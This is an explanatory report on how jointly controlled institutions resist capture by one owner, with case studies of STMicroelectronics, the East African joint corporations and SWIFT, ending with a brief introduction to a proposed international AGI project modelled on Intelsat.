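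The dispute became public on 9 April, when Giorgetti told a press conference that Italy's attitude as a shareholder would be "criticism and opposition" (Fonte, 2025, *Italy says it opposes the CEO of STMicro*). He also accused the managers of selling shares the day before they announced bad results. On the same day, Dufourcq said that the three independent members had vetoed Sala against the wishes of the French members. *STMicro independent board members block appointment of Italy's Sala* (Loève and Vifflin, 2025) gives no reason for the veto.

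The Supervisory Board replied to Giorgetti the next day in a statement that said the shares had been sold automatically to comply with Swiss tax rules and renewed the board's support for Chéry. The annual report gives much the same explanation for every share the two top executives sold in 2025. Both accounts come from the company, however, and American shareholders had separately accused its leaders of misleading investors in 2024.

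Italy then asked for an extraordinary shareholders' meeting to vote on Sala. The board refused, and Sala resigned from the ministry on 30 April, according to *STMicro rejects call to let shareholders vote on Italian board candidate* (Fonte, 2025). Acri's nomination went ahead, and shareholders elected her in May.

### What stopped the nomination

After Tamagnini left, the board had eight members, so a decision needed six votes. The three French nominees and the two remaining Italian ones had only five. If a single independent member had supported Sala, the board could have proposed him.

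By Dufourcq's account, France's equal share did not stop Sala. Dufourcq was hardly neutral, and the French government was backing Chéry at the time. If the French members expected the independents to refuse, they could support Sala without expecting him to be appointed. But the three independent votes were enough to block him, whatever the French members wanted.

The shareholder pact would have obliged ST Holding to vote for Sala, Italy's candidate, but it had no effect because the board never proposed him to the shareholders. An extraordinary meeting would probably not have helped Italy either, since shareholders can elect only people the board has proposed.

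Dutch company law played a smaller part. It allows a company to have a separate supervisory board, whose members must serve the company's interests rather than those of whoever proposed them. This gave the independents a legal reason to refuse a candidate they thought harmful. But the law does not require three quarters of the board to agree, and under a simple majority rule Sala would have had enough votes.

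France's equal share gave Chéry much more protection. The board could not have dismissed him without at least one French vote, and ST Holding could not have voted against him at a shareholders' meeting without French consent. Sala's election would have restored Italy's third vote, and with it the power to block decisions, but Italy would still have needed French support to remove Chéry.

| Obstacle | Did it stop Sala? | Did it help protect Chéry? | Could a firm with one state owner have it? |
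|---|---|---|---|
| Joint veto of the independent members | Yes | Yes | Yes, but it would be easier to get around |
| Board's sole right to propose candidates | Yes | Yes, since a successor needs a proposal too | Yes |
| France's equal half of ST Holding | Apparently not | Yes | No |
| Dutch company law | Only indirectly | Only indirectly | Yes, if it registered there |

A firm with one state owner could therefore have had the rules that stopped Sala, but they would have been less secure. If Italy had owned all of ST Holding and proposed six loyal board members, the three independents could still have blocked a decision at first, because six votes out of nine fall short of the required three quarters. But each member's term lasts at most three years, and the six could have refused to renew an independent's. Once one independent had left, they would have had six votes out of eight, exactly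 three quarters, and could have proposed anyone they liked.

A sole owner of ST Holding might not even have to wait, because shareholders can dismiss board members by a simple majority of the votes cast. With 28% of all votes, ST Holding could do this alone if fewer than about 56% of the shares voted and it could get the dismissal onto the agenda. Currently, France and Italy would have to agree to use either method. The independent board members stopped Sala, but they are harder to remove because two states share ST Holding.

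Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni had more success with a company in which no other state had a share equal to Italy's. In April 2026 Giuseppina Di Foggia was due to leave the electricity grid operator Terna to chair the energy company Eni. The Italian state is the largest shareholder in both. After a warning from Meloni, Di Foggia offered to give up her severance pay, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Government, from Balboni to Barelli* (2026). Meloni's demand may have been reasonable, and it was much smaller than replacing a chief executive. Still, Giorgetti's public attack on Chéry had the opposite effect, at least at first, since the board backed Chéry within a day.

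### Did Italy have a case?

Italy had good reason to complain about the results. Revenue fell from $17.3 billion in 2023 to $13.3 billion in 2024 and $11.8 billion in 2025. Operating profit fell from $4.6 billion in 2023 to $175 million in 2025. Bloomberg calculated in February 2025 that the shares had returned about 5% in five years, compared with 22% for an index of technology companies listed in Paris and about 200% for an American index of chipmakers.

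Some of this was beyond Chéry's control. Demand for car and industrial chips had slumped across the industry, and the American index included companies that had profited from the AI boom. But the company's shares had also done worse than the Paris index, and a shareholder can ask for a new chief executive without proving that the current one caused the decline.

The complaint about unequal influence also has some merit. From 2023 to 2026 both the chairman and the chief executive were French, and the chairman ran a French state bank. Yet the board refused Sala, an official from the Italian economy ministry. It had previously accepted Paolo Visca, an adviser to Giorgetti who joined in 2023, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Stm, new governance aims to heal disagreements with the French component*, so the independents are unlikely to have objected to ministry connections alone. They may have objected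 to Sala personally, or to adding a new member during a campaign against the chief executive, but a dissatisfied owner would naturally want a critic on the board.

The refusal also left Italy without its veto on the board. From Tamagnini's resignation in March until December, Italy had too few members to block a decision alone. Italy was partly responsible, because it could have proposed someone else sooner. The rules that kept a minister's ally off the board also left one of the two main owners with less power to supervise a company in trouble, and they would have had the same effect whatever Rome's motives.

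The Italian government's motives were mixed. Unions had warned of more than 2,000 job cuts in Italy, and the industry minister, Adolfo Urso, demanded a plan that would put the country "back at the centre of the company's development", Fonte reported. Like the governments behind Airbus, Italy stood to gain more from jobs at home than it would lose as a shareholder. The board also said it had unanimously approved the details of the restructuring, so Italy's own nominees had not opposed them.

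Italy achieved more as a host state than as a shareholder. At a meeting in Rome on 10 April 2025, the company confirmed its planned investments at Agrate, near Milan, and at Catania in Sicily. It promised to double capacity at Agrate by 2027 and offered to negotiate with the unions. In September it committed to reducing its Italian workforce only through voluntary departures. During 2025 its staff shrank by 0.6% in Italy and 3.5% in France, though the company may have had reasons other than Italian pressure for this difference.

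### From opposition to a fourth term

The two sides settled their dispute over the board in October 2025. Italy proposed Armando Varricchio, a senior diplomat, for Tamagnini's seat, and Orio Bellezza, who had spent about 40 years at the company, to replace Visca. Shareholders elected both in December. *STMicro names new Italian board members, defusing tension with Rome* (Fonte, 2025) cites a source who said a recruitment firm would probably screen candidates to succeed Chéry, whose term was due to end in 2027.

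STMicroelectronics announced on 27 May 2026 that Varricchio had become chairman and Dufourcq vice-chairman, both until 2029. It was Italy's turn to propose the chairman, so Varricchio's appointment was not a special concession. The annual report shows that this rotation is part of the pact, although il Giornale's *Stm, Chery resterà in sella un altro anno* (2026) describes it as a kind of gentlemen's agreement.

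In 2025, Italy could not dismiss Chéry early without French support. But because his term was fixed, he could stay beyond 2027 only if the board proposed him again, and the three Italian nominees could prevent that by voting together. On 13 October 2026, STMicroelectronics (2026) said that the board would ask shareholders to reappoint him for one more year, until the annual meeting of 2028, so at least one of the Italian nominees must have agreed.

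The company's recovery probably made this easier. It earned $222 million in the second quarter of 2026, after losing $97 million a year earlier, and revenue grew 26%. It also had nobody ready to take over. According to La Lettre's *STMicroelectronics : comment Jean-Marc Chéry prépare le chantier de sa succession* (2026), the company preferred to keep Chéry while it tested two executives in key posts. A successor in 2028 will again need seven of the board's nine votes, so France, Italy or the three independents together will be able to block the appointment.

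## The East African joint corporations: what happened when one partner fell to a dictator

On 25 January 1971 the Ugandan army commander Idi Amin overthrew President Milton Obote. At the time, Uganda, Kenya and Tanzania jointly owned railways, harbours, a postal and telephone service and an airline. Amin's rule became one of the most violent of its time, so the East African corporations are a closer example than Intelsat or the European firms of the danger that shared control is meant to guard against. The corporations lasted until 1977, six years after the coup. When they broke up, Kenya and Tanzania kept more than their share of the property, and Amin's government was left with less than half of Uganda's share.

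### The three presidents

Britain had run most of these services jointly when it ruled the three territories. After independence the new governments kept them, and in June 1967 they signed a treaty that created the East African Community, which also included a common market. The treaty placed the headquarters of the railways and the airline in Nairobi, of the harbours in Dar es Salaam, and of posts and telecommunications in Kampala.

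Whang (2016) used the railways' minutes in *The Collapse of a Regional Institution* to reconstruct how the partners ran them. The chairman of the board was always a Ugandan and the chief executive always a Kenyan. Each government appointed one director, and the East African Authority, which consisted of the three presidents, appointed three more. Ministers from the three countries decided on major changes to charges and wages. The Authority made the final decision when lower levels deadlocked, and each president had a veto because all three had to agree.

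The Authority could settle a serious quarrel. In 1968 the partners disagreed over who should supply 63 diesel locomotives, and Kenya threatened to buy ten on its own. The dispute lasted more than a year, but by September 1969 the presidents had agreed on a formula for the purchase.

### Running without the Authority

The Tanzanian president, Julius Nyerere, gave Obote refuge and refused to recognise Amin or meet with him. The Authority never met again. Only Nyerere, as chairman, could call a meeting, according to Fossey-Warren's *Economic and Political Causes of the Collapse of the East African Community* (2021).

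This soon affected the railways, whose board had no chairman for six months and could not meet. Amin then named a Ugandan, Wadada Nabudere, as chairman, although the law required the Authority's approval. The Tanzanian directors boycotted his first meeting. They came back in September 1971 with a legal opinion that he had no more right to convene the board "than Charlie Chaplin or the Pope". He chaired it anyway until 1973. In 1972 the board and the ministers also argued over which of them could change wages, the kind of dispute that the Authority existed to resolve.

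Still, the corporations kept working. In 1973 the Community's secretary general described the lack of meetings as an advantage, because officials could skip a layer of bureaucracy. American diplomats said in 1974 that the Community had survived worse. The presidents could agree on some things without meeting, and in 1975 they approved a commission to review the treaty.

However, the service was poor, and only 27% of trains ran on time in 1972. The railways were also losing money, mainly because the partners had put off raising their charges for almost nine years, according to internal memoranda in the World Bank's *East African Community*. Tanzania was the main obstacle in the early 1970s. It wanted low rates for some of its farm products and refused to discuss new charges until the headquarters in Nairobi gave more power to the national branches. The partners approved increases in 1974,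 so the delay had begun well before Amin took power.

### Money that stayed in the national branches

Each corporation had a branch in every country, which collected the revenue there and sent the surplus to headquarters. Headquarters used it to pay its own staff, service foreign loans and invest. (A dollar was worth about seven East African shillings in the early 1970s and a little over eight in 1977.)

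According to the railways' minutes, the first serious trouble came in August 1972, when exchange controls began to hold up transfers from Kampala. A year later 25 million shillings were outstanding. The Tanzanian director then insisted that his country would pay only for "reasonable joint commitments". In January 1974 the Kenyan branch manager said he would not release any money until the Tanzanian and Ugandan branches had each paid 18 million shillings. Kenya and Uganda paid shortly afterwards, but the dispute soon resumed. At the end of April 1975 the three branches held 74.5 million shillings between them, while headquarters was 10 million in the red. By July headquarters could not pay some of its staff.

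Mwase, an economist at the University of Dar es Salaam, gives a different account in *Regional Economic Integration and the Unequal Sharing of Benefits*, in which Kenya stopped the transfers first and the others retaliated. Both accounts may be right, since Whang followed the railways and Mwase looked at all the corporations. Mwase reports, for example, that the harbours corporation's Mombasa branch kept 120 million shillings in a secret account while the corporation as a whole was deep in debt.

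Kenya complained that it was using its own scarce foreign currency to keep the corporations going. Mwase calls this a lie and cites each branch's operating results. In 1974 the airline made a surplus of 152 million shillings in Tanzania and 135 million in Uganda, and a loss of 78 million in Kenya. But the Kenyan figure includes the cost of the Nairobi headquarters, so it understates Kenya's contribution. The results are better evidence that the airline could support itself, because its total revenue exceeded its operating costs by 209 million shillings.

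The governments also began holding on to equipment. The railways' guideline allotted 7,000 wagons to Kenya, 4,000 to Tanzania and 1,500 to Uganda, but in 1975 the chief traffic manager told the board that Tanzania was hoarding more than its allocation. Tanzania also bought 20 million shillings' worth of spare parts for its own lines without going through the corporation. In June 1975, during the dispute over transfers, six of the railways' Lake Victoria ships were stuck at the Kenyan port of Kisumu.

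### The break-up

Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda had each guaranteed the full amount of the corporations' loans from the World Bank. After Amin claimed part of Kenya's territory in February 1976, Kenya and Tanzania refused to cover any payment that Uganda missed. The Bank suspended its lending to the corporations in April, and a month later the three governments agreed on fixed contributions.

Relations worsened in July, after Israeli commandos freed hostages at Entebbe airport in Uganda. Amin's government accused Kenya of helping the commandos, and Kenyans in Uganda were killed in reprisal. Kenya then restricted rail freight to landlocked Uganda and demanded payment in Kenyan currency. That month, the chief executive of the railways asked the partners to wind up the corporation at once.

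The airline was the first corporation to stop completely. Uganda had founded its own airline in May 1976. *East African Airways Folds* (1977) reported that on 18 January 1977 Kenya gave its partners one day to pay their share of the running costs. Kenya Airways was founded four days later, so Kenya must have prepared for the break before it issued the ultimatum. On 2 February East African Airways, which owed about $10.8 million, cancelled all its scheduled flights because it could no longer pay for fuel, landing fees or wages.

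Nyerere closed the border with Kenya within days and blamed Kenya for breaking up East Africa. Hazlewood (1988) writes in *The East African Community* that the Community had no clear last day, but puts its end in mid-1977. By then the partners had failed to agree even on an interim budget.

### How much was the coup to blame?

Fossey-Warren, who studied radio transcripts and American diplomatic cables, gives great weight to the Authority's failure to meet. The locomotive dispute supports this view, because in 1969 the presidents had settled a quarrel that their ministers could not. But some of the radio evidence comes from governments that wanted to blame each other. Kenya's foreign minister, for instance, attributed the collapse to Nyerere's refusal to call a meeting but did not mention what Kenya had done.

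Many of the disputes also predated Amin's government. The treaty had separated the harbours from the railways partly because Tanzania was planning to nationalise the harbours and Kenya was threatening to take the railways in return. By early 1969 powerful business interests in Kenya were pressing for a national airline.

Unequal gains were another old grievance. In 1974 Kenya supplied about 77% of the goods that the three countries sold to one another. *The East African community* (1984), a United Nations paper, names the unfair distribution of gains and costs as one of the major reasons for the collapse. The preamble to the three governments' later Community treaty, reproduced by the human rights institute IHRDA, also lists the unequal sharing of benefits as a cause, along with weak political will and too small a role for business and civil society. Governments have reasons not to blame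 their own former leaders in a treaty, but the grievance did affect the corporations directly. In 1975, for example, about 98% of the staff in the railways' supply branch were Kenyan.

Economic policy also divided the partners. Kenya courted foreign investors while Tanzania was building a socialist economy, and their disagreement over taxes helped end the joint income tax department in 1973.

In a 1973 essay that Mwase discusses, Yash Tandon thought the coup had strengthened Kenya, because Uganda and Tanzania, natural allies against their richer neighbour under Obote, were now hostile to each other. Mwase replies that the two countries' officials continued to cooperate in the Community's councils, and that much of the shift in Kenya's favour began before 1971. Tandon also predicted, correctly, that the Community could survive a feud between Uganda and Tanzania, which had few links with each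 other, but not one that involved Kenya.

The coup probably made the collapse more likely by removing the partners' best means of settling disputes. But regular meetings probably would not have saved the corporations. In June 1975 Kenya's attorney general called for the break-up of the Community, and the Authority could not have made Kenya stay, because it needed Kenya's consent to act.

### Why Amin never ran the corporations

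Amin never gained command of the corporations as a whole. The rules gave him one of the Authority's three votes, so he could block its decisions but not impose any. Nyerere's boycott added little to this protection, since Tanzania could have vetoed Amin's proposals at a meeting. The boycott mainly made the partners' disputes harder to settle, including those that had little to do with Amin.

Choosing Nabudere as railway chairman did not give Amin control either. Nabudere had to work with a Kenyan chief executive and directors from the other two countries. He resigned in 1973 because railway workers had disappeared in Uganda, and later helped found a movement against Amin.

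Having their headquarters in Nairobi protected the railways and the airline at least as much as the partner states' votes did. Amin's soldiers could not go there, and could not have done so even if Uganda had owned every share. There is also little sign that he tried to take the corporations over, so the rules on shared control were never seriously tested.

The posts and telecommunications corporation is a better test because its headquarters was in Kampala. Most of its equipment and purchasing had stayed in Nairobi, and Kenya stopped sending it money. According to Mwase, Kenya could have justified this by the fear that Uganda's military rulers would waste the funds. If that was the reason, the power to withhold money did limit what Amin could take. But Kenya also failed to pay the corporation's share to the agents in London who handled its foreign debts. Amin could not have taken that money,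 so fear of him was at best part of the reason.

### Who kept the property

Joint ownership did much less to protect what was inside each country. In Uganda, Kenyan railway employees fled from the terror and refused to return. Outside Uganda, other governments took more than Amin's did. The earlier hypothetical, in which one bad government among three hosts was enough for a seizure, assumed that decent governments would leave joint property alone. But once the partners expected a break-up, even a government with no wish to plunder had a reason to keep whatever was on its soil, because the others might not share what they held.

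Formal ownership mattered little in deciding who kept the airline's three DC-9 jets. According to Yesterday's Airlines, an aviation history site, one jet on the Kenyan register was in Tanzania when the airline stopped operating, and it became Air Tanzania's first aircraft. Kenya kept the other two, including one on the Tanzanian register. ATCNews' *Kenya Airways turns 40* (2017) reports that Kenya Airways also inherited three Fokker propeller aircraft.

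The three governments asked Victor Umbricht, a Swiss mediator, to divide the property. In February 1980 he told the president of the World Bank that there had been no records of the assets, and that the Kenyans had been reluctant to help because they had kept most of them. He published his proposals in October 1981, but the presidents did not sign an agreement until 14 May 1984. Obote was one of them, back in office after Tanzanian troops had driven Amin out in 1979. The text is in the Parliament of Uganda's *The East African Community Mediation Agreement Bill, 2024* (2024). It valued the assets, before long-term debts, at $1,433 million and divided them as follows:

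| Millions of dollars | Kenya | Tanzania | Uganda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets held in the country | 746.4 | 504.8 | 181.4 |
| Agreed share (42%, 32% and 26%) | 601.7 | 458.4 | 372.5 |
| Excess or shortfall | +144.7 | +46.4 | −191.1 |
| Long-term debts to repay | 144.6 | 110.2 | 89.5 |

Uganda's 26% was a compromise between equal ownership, which would have given it a third, and the 13% of the assets it held. Kenya and Tanzania had to make up the difference. Kenya also had to hand over some rolling stock, because a working party had allotted Uganda 1,039 of the 6,863 coaches and wagons the two countries were dividing.

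Joint ownership therefore gave Uganda a claim worth more than everything it had kept, though it had to wait for the money. The agreement used 1977 values and charged interest only from the day of signing, although American consumer prices had risen by about 70% between 1977 and that day. Kenya had eight years to pay and could settle part of its debt by cancelling what Uganda owed it.

Creditors probably did more than the treaty to bring about even this late settlement. All three states had guaranteed the World Bank's loans, and in 1976 the Bank had considered suspending its lending to their national projects as well. Dividing the debts released each government from liability for the others' shares. Britain also agreed to waive the arrears on its own loans to the Community after the signing, according to Hansard (1984). National legislation was slower, at least in Uganda, where the government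 published a bill to enact the agreement only in September 2024.

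## SWIFT: a private firm supervised by several central banks and reached by one government

Banks own SWIFT, the company that carries payment messages between them, and the central banks of eleven countries supervise it together. The United States has twice got what it wanted from SWIFT without needing the consent of these central banks. From 2001 it obtained records of international payments, and in 2018 it pushed SWIFT into cutting off Iranian banks against the wishes of the European Union.

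SWIFT carries payment instructions between banks but never holds the money. When a company in Brazil pays a supplier in Japan, its bank sends a SWIFT message with the names, the amount and the currency, and the banks settle the debt through accounts they hold with one another. *The 2025 Financial and Market Infrastructures and Payment Services Report*, an article by staff of Belgium's central bank, reports that SWIFT connects about 12,000 institutions in more than 200 countries and territories (Versluys, 2025). A bank that loses access can send instructions in other ways, but they are slower and more expensive, so disconnection is a severe punishment.

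SWIFT is a cooperative under Belgian law, based in La Hulpe, near Brussels. According to the Belgian parliamentary report *Wetsvoorstel houdende het toezicht op aanbieders van financiële berichtendiensten* (Vermeersch and Piedboeuf, 2025), it has more than 2,300 shareholders and a board of 25, elected according to how much business each country does. At the time of both disputes, the banks in each of the six countries with the most shares could jointly nominate two directors. American banks therefore had two of the 25 votes, far too few to control the company.

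### Supervision by persuasion

SWIFT is neither a bank nor a payment system, so the usual financial regulations did not apply to it. But many payment systems depend on it, and in the late 1990s the central banks of the G10 (eleven rich countries, despite the name) agreed to oversee it jointly. The National Bank of Belgium leads the oversight because SWIFT is a Belgian company. The European Central Bank and the US Federal Reserve also take part.

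According to SWIFT, the overseers' main instrument is "moral suasion". They can read board papers, security audits and incident reports. They can also question managers and recommend changes, but they do not certify or authorise anything the company does. A wider forum, set up in 2012, shares information with other central banks, including those of China, India and Russia.

This arrangement largely avoids deadlock, because the overseers rarely have to make binding decisions. But it also means that managers can ignore advice they dislike, at the risk of bad relations with the central banks. The International Monetary Fund examined the system after hackers broke into several banks and sent fraudulent SWIFT messages. The hackers had not penetrated SWIFT's own network, but the IMF's *Belgium encouraged to continue strengthening oversight of critical payments node* (2018) still recommended that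 the National Bank of Belgium consider acquiring more regulatory powers, and that the wider forum admit more countries.

### The American subpoenas

SWIFT stored every message for 124 days in two centres, one in Europe and one in the United States, so that either could take over if the other failed. The Article 29 Working Party, a group of European privacy regulators, called this "mirroring". Mirroring protected the service against accidents, but it also put a copy of the message for a payment from Paris to Madrid within reach of American law. SWIFT had the same weakness as the invented firm that kept a full copy of a secret design at each of three sites, because a government that could get the data from one location didn't need access to the others.

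After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury served subpoenas (legally binding demands for records) on SWIFT's American branch. SWIFT complied but negotiated limits. The Treasury could search the data only for terrorism investigations, an outside auditor checked the searches, and SWIFT's representatives could stop any search they thought improper.

SWIFT told the overseers about the subpoenas in 2002, as Jean-Claude Trichet, then president of the European Central Bank, acknowledged to the European Parliament four years later. The central banks kept the matter confidential, and the public learned of it only when American newspapers revealed the programme in June 2006.

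Four days after the first report, the National Bank of Belgium, SWIFT's lead overseer, explained its position in *Oversight of SWIFT* (2006). The central banks monitored SWIFT only where its activities affected financial stability. The subpoenas did not affect it, so they were "outside the purview of central bank oversight". The overseers also had no authority to approve or prohibit SWIFT's compliance.

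This was a defensible reading of their mandate, since central bankers are not privacy regulators. But central banks from ten countries besides the United States knew about the arrangement and treated it as outside their responsibility. Some of them may also have supported it, given the mood after the attacks. Their silence is therefore weak evidence of what they would have done if an American president had wanted the data to use against political opponents.

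Giving the overseers more formal powers might not have helped much. The Federal Reserve could have vetoed any order to refuse the Treasury if decisions had to be unanimous. The other central banks could have outvoted it under a majority rule, but SWIFT's American branch would still have faced a binding subpoena. The overseers' best option would probably have been to make SWIFT move European data out of the United States in 2002, but they had no power to do that.

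The head of one of the supervising institutions may also have helped his own government keep its access. According to the New York Times article that disclosed the programme, SWIFT's executives had considered withdrawing in 2003, and Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, was among the officials who persuaded them to continue.

### What the privacy regulators found

The Belgian Privacy Commission gave its opinion in September 2006 at the request of Belgium's College for Intelligence and Security, according to its *Summary of the opinion on the transfer of personal data* (2006). It found that SWIFT was caught between American and European law and had made "errors of judgement" in dealing with the subpoenas. *SWIFT found in breach of Belgian laws* (2006), an article from the digital rights group EDRi, quotes the Commission's view that SWIFT should have met its duties under Belgian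 privacy law, including giving notice that it was processing the data. In November the European regulators also ruled against SWIFT.

SWIFT (2006) answered the Belgian opinion with more than 60 pages of legal argument. It maintained that it had obeyed all applicable laws because the subpoenas were lawful and mandatory. In *Submits comprehensive legal rebuttal to Belgian Privacy Commission*, the company argued that governments must set the boundary between security and privacy and that private firms cannot make policy. In December 2008, after a longer inquiry, the Belgian commission closed the case and cleared the company of serious breaches.

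SWIFT had a point, since a company cannot obey two contradictory laws, and SWIFT's managers had negotiated better safeguards than the subpoenas required. But they had also chosen to keep a full copy of European messages in the United States, and they kept doing so for years after the first subpoena.

The American government had a reasonable case too. According to *SWIFT en het American Terrorist Finance Tracking Program*, the Treasury acted under statutes and presidential orders on terrorist finance, and it said the data had helped to identify financiers and map terrorist networks. The EU later appointed the French judge Jean-Louis Bruguière to review the programme, and he judged it valuable and its safeguards effective. But none of this gave another government the right to refuse. Until 2010, the only limits on the Treasury's use of European data were those it was willing to accept.

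### Moving the data

In 2007 SWIFT decided to build a new centre in Switzerland. By the start of 2010 it was storing messages between European banks only in Europe, with copies in the Netherlands and Switzerland. The Treasury could still demand what remained in the American centre, such as messages to and from American banks, but it no longer had easy access to messages about payments within Europe.

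The move might not have put the data beyond the reach of American courts, which sometimes order a company with an American office to produce records it keeps abroad. But Washington chose to negotiate, which suggests that it thought a subpoena would no longer be enough, or would do too much damage to relations with its allies. The move also exposed the data to the Dutch and Swiss authorities.

The first agreement failed. EU governments signed it in November 2009, one day before a new treaty gave the European Parliament a veto over such agreements, and in February 2010 the Parliament used that veto. A revised version took effect in August 2010. Under its terms:

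- The Treasury has to send a copy of each request to Europol, the EU's police agency, and SWIFT may release the data only after Europol has confirmed that the request meets the agreed conditions.
- The Treasury may search the data only when it already has reason to connect the person concerned with terrorism.
- An overseer appointed by the EU works in Washington and can block searches.
- The Treasury has to delete data it has not used within five years.
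- Either side can end the agreement.

Europol was a weak safeguard at first. In 2011 its own data protection supervisors reported that it had approved every request, although the written requests were too vague to check properly. Europol also had an interest in approving them, because European police received leads from the programme. In 2013, after reports that American intelligence had tapped SWIFT's network directly, the European Parliament called for the agreement's suspension. The European Commission, which would have had to propose the suspension, declined to do so.

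Even so, the EU now had a say that it had lacked in 2001, mainly because of the data's relocation and the Parliament's veto. Joint supervision by central banks contributed very little. The Parliament had also insisted on better terms after the governments had accepted worse ones, much as the Dutch parliament had pushed its government to take a firmer position on selling uranium to Brazil.

### Cutting off Iran

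SWIFT has often refused to disconnect banks under American sanctions. IBTimes UK's *All North Korean banks cut off from SWIFT* gives Burmese, Syrian and Russian banks as examples, and notes that SWIFT cited its political neutrality. SWIFT also resisted pressure over Iran for years, until 2012.

On 15 March 2012 SWIFT (2012) announced that it would cut off the Iranian banks under European sanctions, because a decision by EU governments now prohibited it from serving them. The Belgian Treasury had confirmed this interpretation, and SWIFT had to comply because it was based in Belgium. Although the order came from the EU, American pressure also played a part, since senators were already preparing a bill that would have allowed sanctions against SWIFT itself.

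Belgium was an unusual host because it had not made the rule alone. EU sanctions need the agreement of every member state, so any of the 27 governments could have prevented the disconnection. One leader acting alone could not have used this law against a personal enemy. SWIFT reconnected the banks in early 2016, after the EU lifted most of its sanctions under the nuclear agreement with Iran.

In May 2018 President Trump withdrew the United States from that agreement, which the EU still supported. In August the EU extended its blocking statute, which forbids European firms to comply with certain American sanctions, to cover the renewed sanctions against Iran (Gibson Dunn, 2018). SWIFT therefore faced another conflict of laws, but this time the law of its host forbade it to comply with the American sanctions.

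FDD (2018), a Washington think tank that favoured pressure on Iran, described the American threat to SWIFT, which could face Treasury sanctions unless it disconnected Iran's central bank and other listed banks by 4 November 2018. Two days before the deadline, Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin told reporters that Washington had "advised SWIFT that it must disconnect" the listed banks (bne IntelliNews, *SWIFT suspends Iranian banks’ use of interbank transfer network*).

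SWIFT suspended some of the banks on 5 November. In a statement quoted in AFP's *US sanctions* (2018), it called the step "regrettable" and said it had acted for the stability of the financial system. It did not mention the American threat, probably because admitting that it had given in would have meant admitting a breach of the blocking statute.

American sanctions threatened SWIFT far more than the blocking statute did. They could have frozen its assets, kept its directors out of the United States and frightened off the banks that own it, most of which need access to dollars. The blocking statute left penalties to the member states, and Belgium had little reason to punish one of its most important companies for complying with the sanctions to avoid ruin. Britain, France and Germany founded a clearing company, INSTEX, in 2019 to help trade with Iran. It completed one transaction before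 they closed it in 2023.

Moving servers to Switzerland had limited what the United States could subpoena, but it did not remove this outside leverage. Congress had similarly used access to the American market to press Intelsat to privatise. The two routes overlap, because SWIFT still had a centre and staff in the United States, where the government could have enforced sanctions directly. But the threat would have frightened SWIFT even if it had had no centre or staff there.

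| What SWIFT did | Who wanted it | Source of their power | Could other governments stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave European payment data to the US Treasury, 2001–2009 | United States | Host-state law | Not directly |
| Gave such data under the agreement, from 2010 | United States | Agreement with the EU | Yes, the EU can refuse requests or end the agreement |
| Cut off Iranian banks, 2012 | EU | Host-state law | Yes, any EU member |
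| Cut off Iranian banks, 2018 | United States | Outside leverage | The EU tried and failed |

The 2018 suspension came closest to capture, because one government determined an important decision by a foreign company against the policy of the company's host. That government acted openly and for a foreign policy aim, not for private gain, and it did not take over the rest of SWIFT's business. But a president with a worse reason could have made the same threat, and neither SWIFT's directors nor its overseers had a way to counter it.

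The Russian central bank's membership of the wider forum did not protect the country's banks either. In March 2022 the EU ordered SWIFT to disconnect seven of them.

### The Belgian law of 2025

In April 2025 the Belgian parliament replaced persuasion with enforceable rules. The Belgian Chamber of Representatives' *Wetsontwerp houdende het toezicht op aanbieders van financiële berichtendiensten* (2025) records that the full chamber adopted the committee's text unchanged. The law covers financial messaging companies in Belgium that handle at least a billion messages a year, and SWIFT was then the only one. DW's *SWIFT slows Trump's Iran sanctions* (2018) put SWIFT's traffic at about 26 million messages a day, and even at that rate SWIFT would pass the threshold in under six weeks.

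The law's sponsor, Koen Van den Heuvel, wanted to keep SWIFT anchored in Belgium and bring it into line with other important financial institutions. SWIFT's chief lawyer told the committee that the existing oversight was effective but would not say whether the bill was a good one. One member complained that such cautious answers made it hard to form an opinion.

The text, in the Belgian Chamber of Representatives' *Wetsvoorstel houdende het toezicht op aanbieders van financiële berichtendiensten* (2025), gives the National Bank of Belgium considerable powers:

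- SWIFT needs its consent for any decision that could significantly change the company's risks (Article 39). The bank can refuse only on legal or prudential grounds or to protect the financial system, and its silence for two months counts as consent.
- If SWIFT breaks the rules or threatens the stability of payments and does not correct the problem in time, the bank can suspend its activities or replace its managers (Articles 82 to 85). In an emergency it can act without setting a deadline first.
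- It can appoint a special commissioner, without whose written consent no part of the company, including the shareholders' meeting, can take a decision (Article 84).
- It can fine SWIFT up to 10% of its annual turnover (Article 90).

At least a third of SWIFT's supervisory board, including the chair, must also be independent, which includes being able to resist improper outside pressure.

These rules would have helped somewhat with the problem of 2001. Article 46 requires SWIFT to identify and reduce the risks from conflicts between countries' laws, and the bank could now press SWIFT to move data for that reason. The bank could probably also refuse consent to a new data centre in a country it considered unsafe. But the law does not clearly cover a decision to obey a subpoena.

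It would have done even less in 2018. Article 71 requires SWIFT to offer its services on non-discriminatory terms and to give written reasons, based on a risk analysis, when it refuses access. SWIFT could have cited the threat of American sanctions as the risk. If the bank had ordered it to keep serving Iran, SWIFT would have faced the same choice as before, but with a larger penalty from Belgium if it refused.

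The law also gives the Belgian central bank, an institution of the host state, binding power over SWIFT, while the other G10 central banks continue to advise. Article 81 allows only non-binding agreements with them. The Belgian bank must consult them before it issues new regulations or guidance, but the article does not require it to do so before replacing SWIFT's managers.

That institution is a central bank, and EU law protects its leaders from government instructions in their European duties. It may use the new powers only for the purposes in the law, which concern the safety of payments and the financial system. A Belgian government that wanted to misuse SWIFT would first have to get round its own central bank. But if it succeeded, the foreign overseers could not veto the appointment of a commissioner.

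The new framework took effect in 2026, but Versluys explains that its obligations apply fully to SWIFT only after formal designation, and expected that designation during the year. A designation takes effect at least six months after the bank notifies the company. SWIFT had planned to replace its 25-member board with a smaller supervisory board that includes independent members, and to create a separate council through which its shareholders could influence strategy.

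## The "Intelsat for AGI" proposal: a treaty project in which the United States holds 52% of votes

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, published by the research group Forethought in January 2026, proposes an international organisation to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do essentially all economically useful mental work. The plan is modelled on the early Intelsat and gives the United States 52% of the votes. It also proposes physical safeguards, such as foreign-controlled shut-down switches, because votes alone would not stop an American government from taking over data centres in the United States.

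The philosopher William MacAskill sets out the proposal in *My favourite version of an international AGI project* (2026). He calls it work in progress, does not plan to continue the research and is sure that many of the details are wrong. In a footnote, he says he has become more hesitant about the idea since he first wrote it, partly because he now thinks it more likely that ordinary commercial incentives will make AI safe. But the proposal includes numbers and a draft treaty, while most proposals of this kind are too vague to test.

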